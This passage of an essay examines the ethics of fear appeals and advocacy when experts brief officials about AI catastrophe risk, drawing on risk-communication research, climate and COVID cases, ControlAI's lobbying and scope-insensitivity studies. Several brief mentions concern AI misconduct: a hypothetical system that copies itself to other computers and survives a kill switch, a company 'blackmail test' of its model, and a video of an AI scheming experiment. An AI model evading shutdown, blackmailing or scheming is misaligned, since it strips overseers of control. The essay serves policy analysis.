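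Fear is proportionate when both the fear and the action people propose because of it match the probability and size of the harm. VandeHei and Allen explain that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, and that the researchers were concerned about systems that would soon be able to improve themselves. A legislator who remembered only that AI could kill all humans might have thought the danger was much closer.

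### Three kinds of warning

Coxon's most famous sentence gave no probability. "Could" is true of both a one in two chance and a one in a million chance, and an official would sensibly respond to these very differently. The sentence therefore fails the condition that the relevant numbers should come with the message. Its claim about what people who build AI believe is also too broad, since some of them disagree. Someone who has no number can still say roughly how likely they think the disaster is, or what would change their mind. It would be better to say "I don't know, but I think it is far too likely to ignore" than to give a falsely precise number.

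Hubinger did give a probability, and he made clear that it was his own. An official would still need to know how it compares with other people's estimates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5 per cent, with no deadline. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups in the tournament later underestimated how fast AI would improve, so their figures may be too low. Hubinger's estimate is still at the high end, particularly for a period of only ten years. If he also gave a committee this comparison, his warning would be a fair use of fear, even if it frightened the members.

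The hardest warning to defend is one that demands a particular law at once. None of the three researchers did this in the posts that alarmed Congress, but a campaigner could easily borrow their words to do it. She might tell a committee chair that AI may kill everyone and that the only responsible course is to pass her kill-switch bill by Friday. Even if the danger is as great as she says, the bill might be useless, for example because a system that has copied itself to other computers would keep running after someone pressed the switch.

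Witte's theory helps explain why such a demand is tempting. A frightened listener wants something to do, and a speaker who confidently offers a remedy will probably be more persuasive than one who admits that nobody knows what would work. That confidence is justified in a campaign against smoking, but a speaker warning about AI may be using well-founded fear to promote an untested remedy, and the deadline leaves the chair no time to check. The campaigner could fairly press for a quick decision if the deadline were real, say because a company was about to release the system. She would then need to explain why that date matters, what the switch could and couldn't do, and whether Congress could repeal the requirement if it turned out to be a mistake.

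## What scientific advisers and advocates owe to officials

When a campaigner urges a committee chair to pass her kill-switch bill by Friday, the chair expects her to choose the facts that help her case, and he can ring an opponent for the facts she left out. If the committee's own scientific adviser made the same appeal, the chair probably wouldn't ring anyone, because he relies on the adviser to have heard both sides already.

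Many lawyers who answered a questionnaire for the Environmental Law Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty* described competing obligations to pick the data that best support a client and to deal properly with the court. An advocate in court can leave out a weak point without deceiving anyone, because the judge knows which side the advocate represents and the other side will raise the point. A scientist advising a minister usually has no opponent in the room, and scientists have no single code of ethics to follow in that situation.

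### Pielke's four roles and stealth advocacy

In *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2015) describes four roles an expert can take towards a decision-maker. He calls them ideal types, so real people fit them only roughly. The table applies them to a minister considering licences for powerful AI models.

| Role | What the expert does | In the minister's case |
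|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of the decision | Publishes a study of how models fail and does not attend |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions that the decision-maker asks | Tells her how often a particular model gave dangerous instructions |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | Asks her to back the licensing bill |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the range of options | Compares licences with liability law, voluntary testing and doing nothing |

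Pielke likens the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go and leaves the choice to them. He describes advocacy as "a noble calling" but condemns stealth advocacy, in which an expert promotes a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. A researcher who tells the minister that "the science requires licences" is doing this, because no experiment can show that a licence is better than a liability law.

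Pielke thinks experts can engage in stealth advocacy without intending to. Two members of the US National Academy of Sciences told him they only wanted to improve public understanding of their subject, without taking a side. He thinks that once an issue is politicised, one side or the other will use whatever such people say. This is too harsh as an accusation, and on Noggle's account nobody manipulates by accident. It is more useful as a warning to groups such as CivAI, whose founders say they don't pitch policies to lawmakers.

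Experts may hide their advocacy because they expect that admitting it would damage their credibility. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), a randomised survey experiment, found no significant loss of credibility. This weakens the main excuse for hiding advocacy, though legislators may be more suspicious than the public.

Pielke thinks the right role depends on the situation. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so someone who knows where it is can tell them to get to the basement. Information can't settle abortion policy like this, because people disagree about what matters. Much of the disagreement over AI warnings is about which of these cases AI resembles. The Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026 talked as if they could already see the danger. Their critics don't think anyone has seen it, and people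 who accept that there is a danger still disagree about how much to give up for safety.

An open advocate can play the minister a frightening clip and then ask for her support. An arbiter could play it too if she had asked what such an exchange looks like. An honest broker would have a harder time, because he would have to present the other options about as vividly, and a company that never opened because a licence was too expensive can't be filmed. Pielke doubts that one person can fill this role on a heated subject and prefers committees. But committees can fail too. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, he accuses the UN's climate panel of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis.

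### Schneider's double ethical bind

In a 1989 interview with Discover magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider described a conflict between warning people and telling them everything. He said that scientists must include all their doubts and caveats, but that they are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, which requires public support and media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

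Schneider's critics usually leave out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon also wrote in the American Physical Society's newsletter that Schneider had said scientists should consider stretching the truth. Schneider had not said this, and Simon admitted it to the editor after the issue had gone to print. Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) argues that the quotation's history in many ways demonstrates what Schneider was complaining about.

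The missing sentence only partly answers the criticism. Anyone who talks of balancing honesty against effectiveness seems to accept that some honesty might be lost, and hoping for both doesn't help a scientist who has to choose. Schneider's practical advice is better than the quotation. He wanted scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to publish longer accounts that people could consult after hearing the short one. He also wanted them to tell audiences that the possible outcomes and their likelihoods are scientific questions, while the choice of how to respond is a value judgment.

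He was objecting to soundbites. Someone who briefs a legislator privately for 45 minutes has time to include the caveats and can't blame the format if they leave them out.

### The case for informing without persuading

In the interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), the psychologist recalls that companies promoting nuclear power and genetic engineering came to him and his colleagues in the 1970s, complaining that the public wrongly thought their wonderful technology was risky. "You're psychologists, do something about it," they said. Fischhoff came to defend what he calls nonpersuasive communication, in which experts give people the facts they need for a decision, in a form they can use, and accept whatever they decide. In a 2007 article he recommended it even for climate change, partly because people who catch scientists spinning the evidence may stop believing them.

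Michael Blastland and colleagues turned a similar view into five rules in the journal Nature in 2020:

1. Inform people, and don't try to persuade them.
2. Give the benefits and harms of each option, without pretending that the evidence is evenly divided.
3. Disclose uncertainties.
4. State how good the evidence is.
5. Correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

Even truthful persuasion is suspect under the rules. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* explains why by defining persuasion as giving reasons selectively to produce a particular result. Every reason a persuader gives may be genuine, but in this sense of the word he isn't aiming at a full and accurate understanding. That is reasonable for an advocate but not for an adviser whom the minister relies on for the whole picture.

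Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the rules on British adults. In April 2021, people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read either a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service website or a balanced version that followed the rules. The two groups trusted what they read about equally, rating it 5.28 and 5.39 out of 7, and were about equally willing to get vaccinated. Among people who began with doubts about the vaccines, those who read the balanced version trusted it more than those who read the persuasive message trusted theirs.

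A second experiment, on nuclear power, supports the rules less clearly. Participants found the balanced message more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power significantly more. An advocate who cares only about the next vote could conclude that one-sided messages work better. Both experiments tested written messages on the public, so they can't show what happens when an official meets the same briefer every few months and can remember being misled.

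A speaker's strong feeling can also mislead. In October 2005, as bird flu spread, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts and technology experts how likely the virus was to start passing efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the health experts generally said about 10 per cent, while most of the technology experts said more. The most likely explanation is that the technology experts had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the health experts had good reason to worry even at 10 per cent, because the disease might kill 15 per cent of those who caught it.

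Fischhoff's position therefore allows an adviser to show his alarm and play the clip, but requires him to say what he is alarmed about and how likely he thinks it is. He could then ask the minister to put the risk in her own words. If she says "more likely than not" when he meant one in ten, the briefing has failed, even if she seemed attentive.

### Whether neutral advice is possible

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists can't leave values out of their advice. Evidence is almost never conclusive, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough before calling something dangerous. That decision should depend partly on how bad a mistake would be. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed cancer in a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Counting the borderline slides as cancer risks needless regulation, while leaving them out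 risks exposing people to a poison.

Suppose a false alarm does harm *F*, a missed danger does harm *M*, and the probability of danger is *p*. Warning people is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, if *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5 per cent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. Two advisers who both put the risk at 20 per cent but weigh these harms differently could therefore honestly give the minister opposite answers when she asks whether to worry.

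One reply, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made to an earlier version of the argument in 1956, is that they should both say "20 per cent" and let the minister set the threshold. It helps, and an adviser who can give a number usually should. But someone has to classify the slides, or decide which AI test results to trust, before there is a number to report, and the minister can't remake all those judgements herself.

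Douglas thinks that values can affect how much evidence an adviser demands but can't replace evidence. An adviser who fears catastrophe may tell the minister that a 20 per cent risk is far too high, but he may not tell her the risk is 60 per cent to get her to sign. Applied to emotional briefings, Douglas's argument also counts against an adviser who stays calm out of habit. A flat tone and a list of caveats can leave an official believing it is safe to wait, and the adviser is partly responsible for that.

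Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, using the case of climate science to deny that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He worries that many people have a false picture of how science works, so showing them how it really works can destroy trust that the science deserves. When someone published hacked emails between climate scientists in 2009, for example, many readers took ordinary rudeness and haggling as signs of fraud.

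*Lying increases trust in science* supports part of this, finding that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. It proposes solving this problem by teaching people that science is fallible, because trust that depends on concealment has little value.

John's argument reminded Moore (2018) of a 1961 survey in which about 90 per cent of American doctors said they would rather not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore complains that people seldom talk about experts' distrust of the public, though they constantly talk about the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as paternalism.

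John's argument seems weaker for officials than for the public. A minister can ask questions and get a second opinion, and she needs to know how shaky the evidence is because she may have to defend her decision when the evidence changes. The argument could excuse an adviser who leaves out laboratory gossip, but extending it to excuse a misleading clip would leave her unable to do her job.

### Hansen and the hot room

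On 23 June 1988, James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He said he had a high degree of confidence that the greenhouse effect was causing it. Much of the country was in drought, and the temperature in Washington reached the high 90s Fahrenheit. Television viewers saw senators and witnesses sweating.

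Tim Wirth, the Colorado senator who had arranged the hearing, later told the PBS programme *Frontline* that his staff had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning couldn't cope. In 2015 he told the Washington Post's fact-checker that he had repeated this story but had since learned that it didn't happen.

If the story had been true, it would have been a clear case of manipulation on several accounts. The heat of a room is not evidence about the climate, and the trick would have worked only if the other senators didn't know about it. Fischhoff and Douglas could both condemn it, since an open window isn't evidence at any threshold. The host would have been at fault, though, and there is no sign that Hansen knew of any such plan.

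The real weather was also misleading, because one hot day in June is very poor evidence of global warming. Hansen addressed this in his testimony by saying that the greenhouse effect made heatwaves and droughts more likely but that nobody could blame a specific drought on it. When events make a case vivid, the best thing a speaker can do is say which part of the impression is wrong.

The more serious dispute was about Hansen's confidence. Afterwards he told reporters that it was time to "stop waffling so much", and some climate scientists who shared his general view thought he had claimed too much too soon. Douglas would say he could reasonably accept a lower standard of proof because waiting was dangerous. Followers of the five rules would want him to disclose that he had done so, and to make sure nobody thought the 99 per cent covered the cause of the warming as well as its existence. Later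 warming confirmed his main claim, but that doesn't establish how confident he was entitled to be in 1988.

### The British advisers' paper of March 2020

On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain's first lockdown, a group of behavioural scientists advising the government wrote a paper on how to get more people to keep their distance. They said that many people did not feel personally threatened, perhaps because the death rate in their age group was low. They suggested using "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to raise the sense of personal threat among the complacent, and said these messages must also tell people how they could reduce the threat.

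In January 2021, more than 40 psychologists, therapists and others complained to the British Psychological Society that psychologists had helped the government covertly frighten people. The society's ethics chair rejected the complaint, saying that the psychologists had acted responsibly and that public fear had been proportionate to the danger. Members of the advisory group, including Stephen Reicher and Susan Michie, later wrote that ministers' attempts to frighten people had gone against most of their advice. Another member, Gavin Morgan, saw the group's role differently and told a writer whose book covers the subject that using fear to control people was unethical.

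The paper was fairly good as advice to officials. It listed several options and assessed their likely drawbacks, as an honest broker would, and nobody has suggested that it frightened the officials who read it. The objection is to what it proposed officials do to the public.

The word "complacent" is the weak point in the paper. In the Imperial College model that ministers were using that month, the risk of death after infection was 0.03 per cent for people in their twenties and 9.3 per cent for people over 80. A 25-year-old who was reassured by the low death rate at her age had understood it correctly, and a message that made her afraid for her own life would have made her view of the risk less accurate. She still had a strong reason to stay at home, because she might infect her grandmother. A frightening message about that risk would have been accurate, and the same paper recommended appealing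 to people's responsibility for others.

Nonpersuasive communication would rule out the threat messaging altogether. Douglas's argument could justify urging people to act early on poor evidence, since thousands might have died because of delay, but not overstating the danger to the young. John's argument could perhaps excuse the overstatement if it protected justified trust in medical advice. The later row suggests that it damaged that trust, at least among people already inclined to distrust the government.

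### Companies as witness, interested party and source

Hansen's data came from the world's weather stations, and other scientists could check his work. When Anthropic's staff tell a committee what Claude can do, they know more about Claude than any outsider and often ran the tests themselves. They also work for the company that the committee may regulate. Anthropic ran the blackmail test itself, for example, and one team member described it as meant partly for policymakers.

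An official needs to hear from companies because they hold much of the best evidence, but she can ask each witness to keep the parts separate. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that AI could go "quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. He also said that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he later explained that he had once held a small indirect stake through an investment fund. Even a chief executive who has never owned shares has an interest in who gets a licence, so senators who asked only about equity would have learned little about his position.

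Reassurance from a company needs the same scrutiny as alarm. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part alone had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95 per cent confidence in each gives only about 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion, and raising that to 95 per cent requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. A witness who calmly says "we have assessed this model as safe" may be relying on a similar argument, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for flaws in it.

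### ControlAI's briefings

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, is a frank account of how ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of the most powerful AI systems, approaches legislators. It covers meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

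One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, acknowledging a concern that AI could cause human extinction, even though people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording. The people she met had all accepted an invitation, so the figure is not an estimate of support in Parliament as a whole.

García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" didn't work well, because she lacked the authority to make the claim. Instead, she showed parliamentarians the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and AI executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and watched them read the signatures. Appealing to experts is a sensible way to inform people who can't assess the technical arguments. But the list includes only people who signed, so an official who sees nothing else can't tell how many experts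 are not worried.

She also brought newspaper articles, a short video of an experiment on AI scheming, and ControlAI's polling with YouGov, in which 87 per cent of the public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She advises keeping about 80 per cent of a pitch fixed and experimenting with the rest to find what "resonates". On Klenk's account, it matters whether an advocate uses an example because it helps a parliamentarian understand how developers train a model, or only because it gets more signatures.

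ControlAI describes its aim as building common knowledge of AI's risks, yet García Martínez counts an official's public support for the campaign as the most important sign that a briefing has gone well. Under the five rules, a briefing is good if the official comes away understanding the evidence, whatever she then does. ControlAI is nonetheless open about its advocacy. It makes what García Martínez calls "a clear ask", and a parliamentarian who hears it can hardly mistake the visitor for a neutral adviser, provided the ask doesn't come as a surprise in the last five minutes.

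### The argument over plain speaking

AI safety campaigners disagree about how much of their own view to tell officials. Some argue that colleagues who fear extinction too often talk about AI-assisted bioweapons instead, because that sounds less strange. They think officials will either notice the evasion or write laws against the wrong danger. They also advise talking about extinction as an obvious and sensible concern, since listeners quickly notice a speaker's embarrassment.

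Others doubt that frankness always helps. They think SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had even less chance of becoming law if it had been stricter. They also argue that nobody should treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. Those who favor frankness reply that they never wanted anyone to fake certainty.

They are right about the choice of subject. A campaigner who names the danger that motivates her avoids the mismatch that Gorin and Dowding object to, and gives the official a chance to disagree with her real reasons. Their advice about manner is riskier. The bird flu survey suggests that people infer a probability from an expert's facial expression, and a speaker who acts as if catastrophe were obvious will convey a high probability even if she never states one.

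The same campaigners complain that safety experts waste meetings wavering between a 25 per cent chance of disaster and a 90 per cent chance. They have a point, because an official whose threshold for action is 5 per cent would act in either case. But it would matter a lot to her that some experienced forecasters had put the chance of extinction well below 5 per cent. Campaigners can therefore leave out their allies' disagreements over the exact figure, but they should tell officials that other people think the risk is far lower.

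### Who is wronged

If a briefer tricks a minister into backing a bill, she can complain that he has interfered with her judgement and will leave her to answer for the result. Her constituents may also have a complaint. They chose her to decide for them, but a briefer they didn't elect and can't vote out has in effect decided this question instead.

One of these complaints can be justified without the other. The minister might find AI dull and tell an aide, "Frighten me into caring about this, and don't tell me how." If the aide then shows her a misleading clip, she can hardly protest that he manipulated her. But her constituents gave no such permission, and she had no right to give it for them. In the British case, the officials had no complaint against their advisers, and any wrong the frightening messages did was to the public.

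Politicians know to some extent what to expect from lobbyists, which is why a selective argument seems a smaller offence from a declared lobbyist than from a trusted adviser. But their awareness doesn't fully justify hard lobbying, because it also affects the public, who take no part in the exchange.

It is less clear whether the public has a complaint when the bill turns out well. Someone who thinks only results matter will say no. But people who live under a law generally also want their representative to have had good reasons for supporting it, partly because she will need those reasons when someone asks her to repeal it. Their complaint therefore seems real, but weaker than when the law does harm.

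### Duties that the rival positions share

Fischhoff, Douglas and Pielke would all want experts to disclose their role, what they stand to gain and how sure they are. John denies that openness is a basic duty, but he can still accept these disclosures where officials need them to judge whom to trust.

An expert can declare her role in one sentence at the start of a meeting, and can change roles halfway through if she says so. *On advocacy and trust in science*, from COMPASS, an organisation that connects scientists with policymakers, defends scientists' right to speak as passionate citizens if they clearly separate what the data show from what they want done, and Schneider made almost the same distinction.

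Declaring interests is harder to enforce. Britain's register of lobbyists covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client, so an adviser employed by a company or campaign can brief backbenchers without appearing on it. Disclosure also doesn't remove bias. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, students estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The students didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Officials therefore still have to get a claim checked when an adviser has declared an interest.

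Vague words about uncertainty are almost as bad as silence. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked the colleagues who had agreed to that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from one in five to four in five. A minister who hears that an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility should ask the speaker what odds they have in mind.

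## Whether vividness corrects officials' neglect of scale

A minister who knows the odds of a catastrophe still has to weigh how bad it would be, and scope insensitivity could distort that judgment. Some advocates hope to correct this by appealing to her emotions. Whether that aim would justify an emotional appeal is a moral question, separate from the factual question of whether vivid appeals make officials respond more to the size of a harm or only make them care more about whatever they have just seen.

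### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a survey in the early 1990s. The economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked members of the American public how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group was told the scheme would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The average rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, an elasticity of about 0.02.

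People have argued about this survey ever since. Exxon paid for the research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when courts could use such surveys to price damage to wildlife, so it had good reason to want them discredited. Critics also pointed out that the questionnaire described the three losses as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the total bird population, so a respondent who went by the percentages could reasonably have thought them all small. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed similar surveys and found that most detected some response to size. The bird survey is therefore an extreme case, though a statistically clear response can still be far less than proportional.

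### How federal officials valued programmes

Officials might do better than shoppers asked about birds, since weighing programmes is their job. In *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, Toma and Bell (2024) tested this on 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Each read descriptions of six invented programmes, such as one providing care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Three bullet points stated how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement. The researchers varied these features so that the best version of a programme did 1,000 times as much good as the worst. For each programme, the officials picked the highest cost at which they would fund it, from a list running from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

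The Office of Evaluation Sciences surveyed officials for the government and reported the results in *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*. When officials had no help, the elasticity of their valuations with respect to a programme's impact was 0.33 (90 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.45). Doubling the impact therefore raised the value they placed on the programme by about 26 per cent, and multiplying the impact by 1,000 raised that value only about tenfold.

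Toma and Bell (2022) broke the result down by feature in a working version of the article. Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58. Their elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.24, and the standard error implies that the true figure is between about 0.05 and 0.43. A sample of 500 members of the public had an elasticity of 0.21 overall and 0.32 for the number of people reached. Neither gap between the public and the officials is large enough to rule out chance, so the study doesn't show that officials are better or worse than the public at accounting for scale.

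Toma and Bell also asked 250 people how much valuations ought to rise when a programme's impact rises tenfold, and the most common answer was ten times. Most people seem to endorse proportionality and then fail to apply it, though an official might have good reasons for a flat response, since launching a programme of any size may help her career. Officials who knew the policy area well were more sensitive to impact, but those who took longer over their answers were not. This suggests that officials had difficulty knowing how to use the numbers, and that paying more attention to them would not have been enough.

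Officials also varied widely around this average. The most sensitive quarter valued programmes almost in proportion to their impact, while the least sensitive quarter gave nearly the same value to a programme and to one with 1,000 times its impact. An advocate who assumes that every official neglects scale will therefore be wrong about some of them.

The study is a limited guide to AI policy. Only 13 per cent of those invited took part, and many knew they had been chosen for their work with evidence, which should have made them more sensitive to scale than their colleagues. They were civil servants valuing helpful programmes on a first reading, while a senator deciding about a possible catastrophe would have months to decide, advisers to consult and voters to consider.

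### Feeling and counting

The psychologists Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, give a reason to expect that stirring officials' feelings would worsen their neglect of scale. They distinguish valuing something by feeling from valuing it by calculation. People who rely on feeling respond to whether something is present but hardly to how much of it there is, while people who calculate respond more evenly as the amount grows.

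*Frozen by stress* describes an experiment in which participants said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some saw the pandas as appealing pictures, and others saw them as plain dots. Those who saw pictures offered about the same for one panda as for four, while those who saw dots offered more for four. By making the appeal vivid, the pictures seem to have removed the effect of the number of pandas.

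The evidence for this finding is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's replication register has no replication of the panda experiment. Its entry *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists only one attempt, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, with a mixed outcome. They repeated a different experiment, in which people imagined receiving either music books, which arouse some feeling, or cash. As in the original, the monetary value of the reward mattered less for the books than for the cash, but the difference explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 per cent in 2004.

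Studies of compassion conflict too. *Compassion Fade* reported in 2014 that people felt and gave most when they saw a single child in need. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, a later attempt to repeat related work with nearly 1,200 people, found more compassion for eight children than for one. The number of children explained about 2 per cent of the variation in compassion. Compassion can therefore rise with the number of people in need, but nothing here suggests that it rises in proportion.

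*Frozen by stress* finds that stress makes people less sensitive to scope, and it cites an experiment in which reminders of death did the same. Frightening officials with talk of extinction may therefore worsen the scope insensitivity it is meant to correct, although research on how people judge prices and quantities may not apply to officials' decisions.

### The arithmetic of a boost

A simple model shows why it matters what vividness changes. Suppose the value an official places on preventing a harm to *N* people is

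*V* = *k* × *N*^*b*

Here *k* is her general level of concern, and *b* is the elasticity, which determines how fast her concern grows with the number of people. If *b* were 1, her valuations would be proportional to the number of people. With Toma and Bell's figure of 0.24, they grow much more slowly. Since 100^0.24 is about 3, she values preventing a harm to 100 people only about three times as highly as preventing the same harm to one person.

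Suppose a vivid appeal multiplies *k* but does not change *b*. For her to value 100 people 100 times as much as she originally valued one, the appeal must multiply her concern by 100 ÷ 3, or about 33. The table shows the results, with her original value for one person set at 1.

| People harmed | Proportional value | Her value before the appeal | Her value after a 33-fold boost |
|---|---|---|---|
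| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9 | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 28 | about 900 |

The boost makes her valuation correct only for 100 people. She now overvalues harm to one person by a factor of 33 and undervalues harm to 10,000 people by the same factor. If every advocate who visits her is equally vivid, all her valuations rise by the same factor, and she still values harm to 100 people only three times as highly as harm to one.

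An advocate could reply that he only wants to make one very large harm vivid, not the small ones. He would then need the right boost for that harm, which is *N*^(1 − *b*), or about 1,100 for 10,000 people and 36,000 for a million. He also can't stop other people from making smaller harms vivid, and they often have real victims to describe.

Real appeals probably produce much smaller boosts than these. In the experiments that Blondé and Girandola pooled, vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation. The officials' valuations in Toma and Bell's study varied so widely that a shift of that size would multiply a typical valuation by about three. The conversion is rough, since attitudes aren't measured in dollars, but it suggests that an ordinary vivid message would fall far short of the boost needed even for 100 people.

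### What the model assumes

The figure of 33 depends heavily on the estimate of *b*. The required boost is about 79 at the lower end of the estimate's margin of error and about 14 at the upper end. The model also applies the same *b* to every size of harm. Toma and Bell asked about ordinary government programmes, and nobody knows whether officials respond to millions of deaths in the same way. The model assumes that all the harms are equally bad for each victim and equally likely, so an official would have to allow for probability separately.

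The assumption that value should be proportional to numbers is also disputable. Some people think the first few deaths in a disaster matter more than later ones, perhaps because they show that a system has failed. If the proper value rose only with the square root of the number, 100 people would deserve ten times the concern of one, and the required boost would fall from 33 to about 3. Others think extinction is worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, because it would also prevent all future generations. On their view, the gap is larger than the table shows.

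Finally, the table takes the official's original value for one person as correct, but an elasticity measures only how steeply valuations rise, not whether they are too high or too low. A flat response could equally mean that she cares too little about large harms or too much about small ones. In the second case, the remedy would be to lower her concern for small harms, which is hard to do with a frightening video.

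### Making the size itself visible

Some kinds of vividness might raise *b* instead of *k* by making the number itself easier to grasp. The single kidnapping plan in the NCITE material is equally chilling whether the world contains one unguarded model or 5,000. To convey the count, a presenter could show how short the list of such models would have been a year or two earlier, then scroll slowly through all 5,000 names. Viewers would then feel differently about a large number than about a small one, which is the minimum needed to correct scope insensitivity.

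Toma and Bell's results give some indirect support for this idea. Officials responded most to how long benefits lasted, perhaps because days and years are easy to picture. But attempts to make people feel the size of numbers have had little success so far. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) reports that charts showing people as human figures have at best a small effect on helping. Toma and Bell also note that laboratory methods for making people more responsive to size have not replicated consistently.

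*Evaluating Affective Objectives* also describes a suggested remedy for people's numbness to large numbers, which is to play down the wider scale of a tragedy or omit it. This might increase donations, but it would be a strange way to correct an official's neglect of scale, since it obscures the fact she is supposedly neglecting. It also fails the condition that the relevant numbers should come with the story.

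### Aids without emotional content

Toma and Bell found two ways to make officials more sensitive to a programme's impact, neither of which relied on emotion. The first was to show two versions of the same programme side by side on the screen. One was always the highest-impact version, and the other was worse in one respect, such as the number of people it reached. This raised the elasticity by 0.26, from 0.33 to about 0.59. At 0.59, officials value a programme with 100 times the impact about 15 times as much, rather than about five times as much.

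The second aid was an impact calculator, which converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person who benefited. For example, suppose a programme reaches a million people and gets a tenth of them to click on an advertisement for a health group. If one in 100 of those who click joins the group, it gains 1,000 members. If the programme costs $5 million, that is $5,000 per member for one year. The officials already had the numbers they needed to work this out, but seeing the answer raised their elasticity by 0.20.

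Both aids worked mainly by lowering the officials' valuations of low-impact programmes. They barely changed valuations of the highest-impact programmes. If the aids improved the officials' judgement, the officials' main mistake had been to overvalue low-impact programmes, and there is little sign that they had undervalued high-impact ones. This counts against the simplest case for vivid appeals, which assumes that officials are not concerned enough about the largest harms. It doesn't refute that case, since none of the programmes involved a catastrophe.

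The aids have weaknesses of their own:

- The officials did no better on later programmes once the help was gone, so a briefer would have to supply a comparison every time.
- When two versions appeared side by side, officials noticed which was better but made less of how much better it was.
- In the larger sample of the public, the comparison clearly made people more responsive to the number of people reached. The calculator clearly helped only with the other two features.
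- A calculator gives bad answers if someone puts bad numbers into it.

The last weakness is the most serious for AI. In the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, AI experts put the risk of extinction about eight times as high as experienced forecasters did. The cost per life saved would differ just as widely depending on whose estimate was used, and a briefer who showed only one result would hide the disagreement behind a precise number. The briefer could instead show both results, and could also use the same measures to compare the risk with one the official already handles, such as a pandemic.

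Since 1981, presidents have required American agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and an older law makes agencies give reasons for their rules. Chen and Libgober (2022), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested simple versions of both requirements on a representative sample of ordinary Americans. Of the two, only giving reasons significantly reduced scope insensitivity. Cost-benefit analysis may have helped a little, but the experiment couldn't establish that it did, or that it was less effective than giving reasons. Asking for both was not much better than asking for reasons alone.

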